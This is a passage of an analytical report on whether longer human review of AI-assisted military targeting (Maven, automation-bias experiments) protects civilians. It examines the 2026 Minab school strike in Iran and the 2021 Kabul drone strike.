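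The nearest public evidence on American staffing comes from exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven. She found that the corps, with about 20 people, could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

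If the two cells did the same work, the staff time behind each target fell by about 99 per cent. Much of the time saved could be the data gathering that Cukor complained about. The comparison covers only headcount and output, so it does not show whether the smaller cell made more mistakes. An exercise is also a poor test of that, because it has no real civilians for a hurried analyst to miss.

The corps wanted to go faster still. Its ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions are not strikes, and some may need only a glance, but 72 seconds would be very little time to assess an unfamiliar building with people inside.

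### How accurate is the software they are checking?

The time a reviewer needs depends partly on how often the software is wrong. The accuracy figures usually quoted for Maven are old. In early testing, it correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent.

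Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Manson said the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that American staff gathered new satellite images and had the models retrained overnight. CSIS says Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no new recognition rate. The newer public figures are about speed. For example, one official estimated that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models then made it another five times faster.

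Even an up-to-date recognition rate would not measure the accuracy of strikes in Iran. Missing a tank counts as an error but doesn't lead to a strike on it. Labelling a bus as a tank is more dangerous for civilians, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often that happens. Analysts may also catch a false label before a strike. Many targets in Iran were buildings, and staff could be wrong about who was using a building even if the software recognised it correctly. Multiplying the old 40 per cent error rate by 13,000 targets would therefore not give a valid estimate of mistaken strikes.

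## Do people catch more AI errors when they have more time?

More time often helps people catch AI errors, but not reliably. In several laboratory experiments, people rejected more wrong advice from a machine when they had longer to decide. Other experiments found no clear difference, and in one study people followed the AI more often when they had extra time for the final decision. All of these experiments gave people seconds rather than minutes or hours, and none could measure mistaken strikes or civilian deaths.

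### Two ways to misuse advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the advice is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of the Patriot air-defence system in 2003. Established practice was to default to the system's automatic settings, and failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

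Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Researchers running an experiment on review time need to count both the bad advice that people accept and the good advice that they reject. A reviewer could avoid approving any wrong targets by rejecting every recommendation, or avoid refusing any right ones by accepting every recommendation.

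Automation bias can also lead to omissions, where a person overlooks a problem because the software raised no alarm. For example, an analyst on a targeting staff might miss a clinic beside the target because the software had not marked it. The experiments described here mostly test whether people accept a wrong recommendation, so they provide little evidence about omissions.

### What the West Point study measured

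Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After answering, they received an identification from an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

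The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey, which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

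The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The cadets had 516 of these rounds, so they would have received correct advice in about 258. The study counts 229 rejections, which would mean they rejected almost nine out of ten correct suggestions. That is hard to believe of people who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already correct and the cadet kept it.

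The study cannot isolate the effect of time. People had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. These limits applied to the first identification, before the advice appeared, and neither paper describes a limit on the decision to accept or reject the advice. The figures for automation bias come only from the easier rounds, so they can't be used to compare the two time limits.

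The nine-country study has the same problem. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but this could be because they had three seconds less, because they could see less of the aircraft, or both.

The West Point results are more useful for comparing different kinds of reviewers. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. Training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets volunteered, answered three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more common, and were better at the task. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, so many of them had little reason to trust their own first answer.

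Knowing a little about AI may not help. Across the nine countries, people with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most.

### What happens when the time is cut

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) varied time separately and tested people who do this kind of work for a living. They asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other laboratory staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The participants first worked without AI, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

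The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if a person first gave a right answer, then changed to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that one type of genetic test requires. Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates (about 7 per cent) in each condition.

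The countdown may have affected how large the errors were. In those 19 cases with the countdown, the average estimate was off by 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 points without it. But the errors varied so much within each small group that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group that did the task twice without AI, so some answers may have changed only because people are often inconsistent when they estimate the same image two weeks apart.

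There is firmer evidence of a small shift across all 560 estimates. On average, people moved 55 per cent of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's with the countdown, compared with 49 per cent without it. If a pathologist first said 20 per cent and the AI said 40, the final answer would be about 31 with the countdown and 30 without. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same estimates, reports that average confidence hardly changed, at 3.63 out of 5 with the countdown and 3.65 without. If people reviewing targets behave the same way, a commander could not rely on them to report that they were depending more on the software.

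The AI reduced the average error, with and without the countdown. But at the 25 per cent threshold, it led people to change their answers from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. Approving a strike is also a yes-or-no decision, so software that makes estimates more accurate on average could still lead to more wrong approvals.

A larger experiment found a much clearer effect of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to imaginary aliens. All the rules and symptoms were on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Some participants had no timer, while others saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle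 but could overrun it.

| Form of help | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| AI advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes recommendations of inferior medicines as well as wrong ones. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, the timer cut the average time from 76 seconds to 41, and people followed bad advice much more often. The rise was smaller among people who answered before seeing the advice, and may have been due to chance. The average score of those who saw the advice with the puzzle hardly fell, because following the AI was usually a good way to save time. A headquarters that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy could therefore miss an increase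 in how often they followed bad advice.

The timer lowered scores most among people who had no AI. This complicates the case against using AI when time is short. If staff have 40 seconds and cannot get more, removing the software could make their decisions worse, even though the software makes some of their errors more likely.

### What happens when people have to wait

People may not spend longer on a decision just because a time limit is removed. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested an enforced delay. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, based on details such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. They then judged 36 more cases with the AI's prediction on the screen. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early.

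In eight of the cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so the student's details gave people a fair chance of noticing the error. People rejected the false prediction 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. This is the most direct evidence that a delay can help people catch errors, but the group was small and the statistical range runs from almost no benefit to nearly 2 percentage points for each extra second. A delay also doesn't guarantee more thought, as only 15 of the 47 people said they frequently used all the time available.

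In the other 28 cases, the workers disagreed with the AI about 10 per cent of the time, however long the delay was. The researchers think the workers had no knowledge of these cases that the AI lacked, and so had nothing to add.

A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. This time, participants saw three useful facts about each student that the AI did not have. Some had 25 seconds per case when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the rest. Others had about 18 seconds for every case, or a random mix of 10 and 25. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group, including one that worked without AI.

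The results were worse when the AI was both unsure and wrong. Given 25 seconds, people working without AI got 61.8 per cent of these cases right, while people who also saw the AI's wrong prediction got 37.5 per cent right. That figure rose to 43.8 per cent when the researchers also told them that the AI's confidence was low. The extra time did not undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer first, even though people had information that the AI lacked.

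### Null and contrary results

Before their large experiment, Swaroop and colleagues ran a smaller one in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People who saw the advice with the puzzle followed bad advice 56 per cent of the time with the timer and 51 per cent without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who had worked with the timer tended to stay fast after it was removed, so the researchers used separate groups with and without the timer in the larger experiment. If staff officers form the same habit, a commander who gives them more time after weeks of rushed approvals may see less improvement than expected.

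*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) found no effect of either time or AI recommendations on how often participants chose to attack. In the experiment, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy acted as drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96 per cent of cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2 per cent where it was clearly wrong. In difficult cases, where an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger friendly troops, they attacked 60 per cent of the time.

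This doesn't establish that 4 seconds is enough. The paper does not report how often the AI was wrong or how often people followed wrong advice, and the difficult cases had no agreed right answer. The clear cases were so easy that extra time could have improved the results only slightly.

In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants chose uninhabited vehicles for missions and could accept or reject an automated recommendation. They caught fewer incorrect recommendations when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, according to the summary by Salatino and colleagues.

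More time can also make people rely on AI more. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of extra study time varied by task. With extra time to reconsider, people were more likely to follow the AI. A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry keep their first answer because changing it takes effort. This result may not apply to a reviewer who sees the software's recommendation from the start, because that reviewer never forms an independent first answer.

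Extra time can also give people more opportunity to overrule good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work published by Rice and Keller in 2009, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people followed the aid and matched or beat its performance. Whether a longer review improves decisions therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer or the software is more often right when they disagree.

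### Why extra time may change nothing

Rastogi and colleagues use a simple model of how people combine their own evidence with a machine's advice. If a building is equally likely to be military or civilian before anyone examines it, and the reviewer weighs the other evidence correctly, the model reduces to:

$$\frac{P(\text{military})}{P(\text{civilian})} = E \times A^{\beta}$$

Here *E* measures how strongly the reviewer's own evidence points to a military building, and *A* measures how strongly the software's recommendation does. A value of 1 means the evidence points neither way. The exponent *β* is the weight the reviewer gives to the software, and it should be 1. If the result is above 1, the reviewer concludes that the building is military.

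Suppose the software recommends a building as a target. It is three times as likely to do this if the building is military than if it is civilian, so *A* is 3. The reviewer has seen families coming and going, which is four times as likely if the building is civilian, so *E* is ¼. With the correct weight, the result is ¾ and the reviewer rejects the target. If the reviewer gives the software too much weight, with *β* at 1.5, the result is about 1.3 and the reviewer approves the target.

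This excessive weight is a form of anchoring. People start from the first answer they see, adjust it using other evidence, and tend to stop once they reach a plausible answer. Adjustment takes effort, so people in a hurry stop sooner. More time can bring *β* closer to 1, and in this example that would change the decision.

But if the reviewer has no independent evidence, *E* is 1, and the result is above 1 whenever the reviewer gives the software any positive weight. More time might make the reviewer less confident, but it would not change the answer. This fits the experiment with enforced delays, where extra time helped when the student's details showed that the prediction was false and made no difference otherwise.

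The same problem affects the Israeli officer B.'s 20-second check for a male voice. More time would not have helped B. notice that a target was a civilian man, unless B. had used it to check something else, such as who was now carrying the phone.

Reviewers may also stop looking carefully if they rarely find an error. Errors were common in the laboratory studies, where about half the advice in the aircraft task and about 42 per cent of the predictions in the first student experiment were wrong. If Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time, as the Israeli army's sample suggested, about one name in ten would be wrong. If software was right 98 per cent of the time, about one in fifty would be wrong.

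Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software could therefore make reviewers worse at catching the remaining mistakes but still leave fewer mistakes overall. For example, if software is wrong about 10 per cent of targets and reviewers catch half of those errors, 5 per cent of targets are still wrong. If better software is wrong about 2 per cent and reviewers catch only a tenth of those errors, 1.8 per cent are still wrong.

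### What applies to targeting staffs

The finding most likely to apply to military strike reviews is that people are swayed by a wrong recommendation even when they have information that should lead them to reject it. This happened in tasks as different as logic puzzles and tumour images, and among trained laboratory staff as well as online volunteers. Shortening an already very short review also seems likely to make the problem worse in some tasks, at least when the reviewer has the means to spot the error.

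Nobody can use the increase from 48 to 67 per cent in the student experiment to predict how many mistaken strikes another 15 seconds would prevent. People in these experiments also typically had between 4 seconds and a little over a minute for each decision, which is shorter than many real reviews. B.'s 20 seconds falls within that range, but the reviews The Washington Post described took between three minutes and five hours. None of these experiments tests whether people catch more errors in 30 minutes than in three.

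The laboratory results could underestimate the value of longer reviews, because the volunteers already had all the available evidence and could use extra time only to think about it. A targeting staff could use an extra hour to request newer imagery, ask another agency or watch who enters the building. Any of these could give the reviewer the independent evidence that is missing when *E* is 1. Spending the hour rereading a file that the software assembled would probably help much less.

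Time pressure in a headquarters also differs from time pressure in these experiments. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel it from the number of samples they have to get through, not from a countdown on each one. The same is true of an analyst with hundreds of targets. A rule that gave each target ten minutes without reducing the number of targets or adding staff could lead to longer shifts and more tired reviewers, and none of these experiments tests whether the extra time per target would make up for that.

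People might take more care over a real strike than over a puzzle. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes an experiment in which participants could pay to check a machine's advice with a calculator. They checked more often and rejected more wrong advice when a decision carried a higher financial risk. Losing a small payment is very different from killing someone, but the result suggests that higher stakes can make people more alert.

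The Belgian study gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. On a scale from –100 to 100, the cadets and officers rated their responsibility for a decision at about 75 without AI and 69 with it. The rating also fell from 73 when they had 15 seconds to 71 when they had 4. These changes are small and come from a simulation, and feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily mean making more errors. But the results suggest that an AI recommendation and a short deadline could each weaken the sense of responsibility that might lead a reviewer to check.

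The volunteers also had no superior demanding more targets and no orders about how far to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require personnel to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, so even people who resist automation bias could make errors. Under a policy like the one +972 Magazine's sources described for Lavender's lists, more time for each name would help only if officers also had to look at the evidence.

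## Why did review fail before the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Review failed mainly because reviewers relied on a record of the target that was about ten years out of date. Senior commanders also reportedly bypassed alerts telling them to recheck old intelligence. A compulsory check of recent satellite images would probably have saved the school, but more time with the same record probably would not have.

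### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lower counts are probably more reliable because they are based on individual names. Airwars (2026) identified each victim in its minimum count, and the Minab prosecutor cut an earlier total of 168 after further investigation. The New York Times (2026) cited a higher figure from Iranian officials. The highest count comes from Iranian state media, which reported that 168 children and 14 adults died (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN). Some early reports gave 168 as the total for adults and children together, so what the number referred to may have changed as it spread.

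| Source | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a foetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times, March 2026 | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen, July 2026 | 182 | 168 |

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. One of them told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that a strike had hit the school. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. A general from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, then led a formal investigation and submitted a report in April.

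Central Command kept the report. Cohen reports that it also restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered them to do so. One US official said the formal investigation replaced that step, but Cohen's sources said the two could have run at the same time.

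Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

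### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its own building had once been part of their base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence separated the building from the base by 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

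The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, where officers used that data to create the coordinates. The building was on a US target list, according to Washington Post reporting carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), so the missiles probably hit the building that planners had chosen. A better estimate of the blast or the weapon's accuracy would not have corrected the mistake.

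At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office warned of long-standing deficiencies in the system.

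The building also passed several later reviews. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after 2019 (Kaine, 2026). His letter drew on public reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation, but The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building more than once without updating the database. Nobody has said publicly what those reviewers looked at. If they checked only that the building was still standing and its file was complete, they could have approved it every time.

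A former senior defense official gave a somewhat different account in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The official said specialists designate targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, but may not review an entry again until someone considers a strike. Either way, the last check before the attack had to catch any changes since the building was added to the database.

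### Why nobody corrected the record before the attack

When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, American intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times also reports that officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the agencies send them, although staff sometimes skip verification in the opening days of a war.

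According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the software staff used to develop targets repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

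The alerts reportedly marked the intelligence as old, but no public account says that they identified the building as a school. It is also unclear how many targets had an alert. Staff could perhaps have checked a few dozen in a day, but if most targets had one, acting on the alerts could have meant postponing much of the opening attack. CNN's sources said that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time, which suggests that the problem went well beyond Minab.

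This shortage of time was partly the attacker's choice. American forces were ordered to begin an extensive assault in the last days of February, and they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The need for surprise may have justified rushing some of those strikes, but probably not a strike on a fixed building whose target file was already old.

The imagery was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. That is about 14 times the 180-day age limit that the 2015 American rules set for imagery used in damage estimates, although the classified rules that replaced them may set a different limit.

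Once the attack began, there may have been little chance to correct the mistake. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles struck. A teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute after the first, but a Red Crescent doctor said the principal had time to move pupils to a prayer room and telephone their parents. If the teacher is right, there was no time for a useful review between the first two missiles.

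### Which reviewers were missing?

On Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had recently dismantled most of its civilian-harm units, which looked for risks to civilians, and cut their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings from Bloomberg's September investigation.

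Central Command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that the command had only one person assigned to the work, according to TribLive, but he gave no other number. Even if he is right, that would not show that anyone on the team had examined the school.

A team of ten might still have missed the school. If they had started on the day of the attack, they would have had about seven minutes per target, and they might have focused on the largest bombs or the most crowded districts. But a target list usually takes much longer than a day to prepare, and a specialist in civilian harm would have had reason to examine a building next to a town's shops and clinic.

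The team might also have improved the no-strike list. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped after the cuts. Nobody has disclosed whether the Minab school was on the list. If it was, checking the target list against it should have flagged the school, but if it wasn't, staff could have done that check correctly and still approved the school as a target.

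It is also unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting, the optional check by outside intelligence agencies. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. But vetting would have helped only if the agencies had looked for new evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the wrong label, so a reviewer who only compared the target with the agency's database would have found a match.

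Even less is known about the legal review. Just Security says that military lawyers work in the targeting process at each level of command. But no public account appears to say whether a lawyer reviewed this building, how long the review took or whether the lawyer knew about the alerts. It is therefore too early to conclude either that a lawyer approved the strike or that commanders left the lawyers out.

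### Did AI cause the mistake?

Early accounts mostly blamed people. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI and other software, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argued that the Pentagon was responsible as an institution.

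By September, officials involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that overreliance on Palantir's Maven system had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and the staffing cuts. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the finding Erfan summarises.

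The early and later accounts can both be right. The compound entered the target database well over ten years ago, before the Pentagon had Maven, so Maven did not create the false label. But Maven still contributed if staff checked less carefully because they expected it to find problems, which would be an omission caused by automation bias.

Conflicting reports about alerts complicate this explanation. CNN's sources said that a target-development platform warned commanders, while Bloomberg's said that Maven failed to flag the problem. Staff may have been using two systems, or Maven may have shown a general warning about the age of the data without detecting the specific conflict over the school. If commanders saw a warning and overrode it, better software might have made no difference.

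Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither report says Claude proposed the school, which was already in the database.

It is hard to know whether the strike would have happened without AI. A slower staff might have attacked fewer targets on the first day and never reached the school. But the same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps and poor intelligence work. At Minab, AI probably contributed more by allowing a faster campaign with fewer checks than by misidentifying the building.

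Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may accurately describe what the company had agreed to provide. But if some staff thought Maven was checking the intelligence, and Palantir thought this was the military's job, each could have left the check to the other.

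After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, errors and reasons to disqualify the target. By November, the company's new pitch emphasised civilian protection (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). The feature suggests that Palantir thought software could help to catch this kind of error. It does not prove that the old software caused the deaths, since companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause.

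The feature could have caught this error in seconds if it had access to the analyst's 2019 note, recent imagery or an ordinary online map, but not if it could search only the official database, which contained the same wrong label. No public test shows how many errors it catches or how many false alarms it raises. Commanders in a hurry could also bypass its warnings, as they reportedly did with the earlier alerts.

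### Was the strike unlawful?

The school was a civilian building, and its past use by the military did not make it a lawful target. The main legal dispute is whether the attackers took all feasible precautions to verify what it was. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded from the use of outdated intelligence that they had not. Amnesty International analysed more than 30 satellite images of the school and the base. It pointed out that journalists quickly established after the strike that the two were separate, and argued that governments with far better intelligence could have done the same.

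Journalists knew which building to examine, while Central Command's staff had to find one bad entry among more than 1,000. But Just Security makes a strong case that checking was still feasible. The building could not move, imagery of it was easy to obtain, and unclassified pictures showed its new use. The bypassed alerts, which came to light in July, strengthen that case. American law allows for a reasonable mistake made in good faith, but relying on old data is harder to call reasonable if the system has flagged it as old.

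The introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), a guest post on a law-of-war blog, also raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a military base. The law requires defenders to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Even if Iran broke that rule, the United States still had to verify that the building was a military objective.

Calling the strike a war crime requires more than showing that it was unlawful. In March, Just Security argued that a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, would probably fail because the attackers do not seem to have known that the building was a school. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law as more realistic, because negligence can be enough for that charge. In September, however, heise online's *UN* (2026) reported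 that the United Nations considered the strike a war crime.

The alerts also matter to commanders' liability, which Just Security assessed on the assumption that nobody had specifically warned them about the error. They now appear to have had a warning about old data, though not about a school. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who knowingly ignored the risk could therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Rome Statute.

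### Would more time with the same file have helped?

More review time would probably not have prevented the strike. Reviewers had several opportunities to correct the school's entry before the war, without the pressure of the opening attack, and they left it unchanged. If the file contained only an old label and matching coordinates, a reviewer with another ten minutes would still have had no evidence to challenge the entry.

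A longer look could have helped if the file contained a picture of a school labelled as a naval building. This is possible, because imagery that was seven years old would date from about 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Extra time would have been particularly useful if the reviewer had examined the picture before reading the label, but somebody would still have had to doubt an entry that several colleagues had approved.

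### Would a forced check of fresh imagery have helped?

Showing reviewers a recent picture of the site is the change most likely to have saved the school. The playground, separate entrances and dividing wall were all visible from above, and an analyst had spotted changes at the site years earlier. A reviewer who saw them would have had good reason to question the military label. Even if doubt remained about how the building was used, the law would have required the attackers to presume that a school was civilian.

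The check would have taken staff time, but not an impossible amount. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 21 people. If only 300 of the targets had old files, seven people could finish in a shift. These figures are illustrative and assume that suitable images already exist. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, so even 21 trained analysts might have been hard to spare. But he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

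Central Command already had alerts, but commanders could bypass them. A stronger rule would have kept a target off the approved list until someone had recorded the date of a new image and what it showed. The reviewer would also have needed to ask what the building was now used for. Someone who only compared its outline with the old picture could have confirmed that it was the right building but missed that it was a school.

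A check like this would not catch every such mistake. If a school had opened inside the old naval building without changing its walls or yard, a satellite picture might have shown nothing unusual. The mistake at Minab was easier to catch because the site had visibly changed.

### Could a lawyer with a veto have stopped the strike?

Independent legal review would have caught the error only if the lawyer had seen that the intelligence was old. Just Security argues that a review based on the same outdated label would have missed it, and this is probably right. A lawyer who read that the building belonged to a naval base would have applied the law correctly to a false fact, and neither independence nor the power to veto the strike would have revealed the school's playground.

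A lawyer who saw one of the alerts could have asked for the date of the latest image and refused to clear the target until somebody obtained a newer one. A veto would have mattered because the senior commanders who reportedly chose speed could have overruled an ordinary legal adviser. A lawyer whose career depended on them might also have been reluctant to delay the opening attack of a war.

One lawyer could not have examined more than 1,000 files properly in a day, but that may not have been necessary. The lawyer could have held every fixed target that had an unresolved alert with a single decision and let the rest of the attack go ahead. Analysts would then have had to check the Minab building against newer imagery before anyone could approve the strike.

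## Do earlier strikes show that slower review protects civilians?

Earlier strikes provide some evidence that slower review protects civilians, but it is limited. In Afghanistan, planned airstrikes led to far fewer reported civilian deaths than hurried ones, but the two kinds of strike differed in much more than review time. American forces have also killed civilians after watching them for hours. Most of the useful records date from before armed forces used AI in targeting.

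### Eight hours of surveillance in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is the best-documented case against relying on time alone. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The team in Qatar that directed the attack had followed the target, a white Toyota Corolla, for about eight hours. The official accounts do not mention AI.

Three days earlier, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. The strike cell then received more than 60 reports of further threats in 36 hours, several of which mentioned a white Corolla. CENTCOM's press briefing, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), gives a timeline of what followed. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, and the men in it collected a bag.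 Drones tracked the car to the office of an aid organisation, where men later loaded it with items that analysts took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it at 4:53.

The strike cell therefore had eight hours to study the car but only two minutes to see who was in the courtyard. It reported two adult men. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. According to CBS News, he told reporters that nobody had noticed the child at the time.

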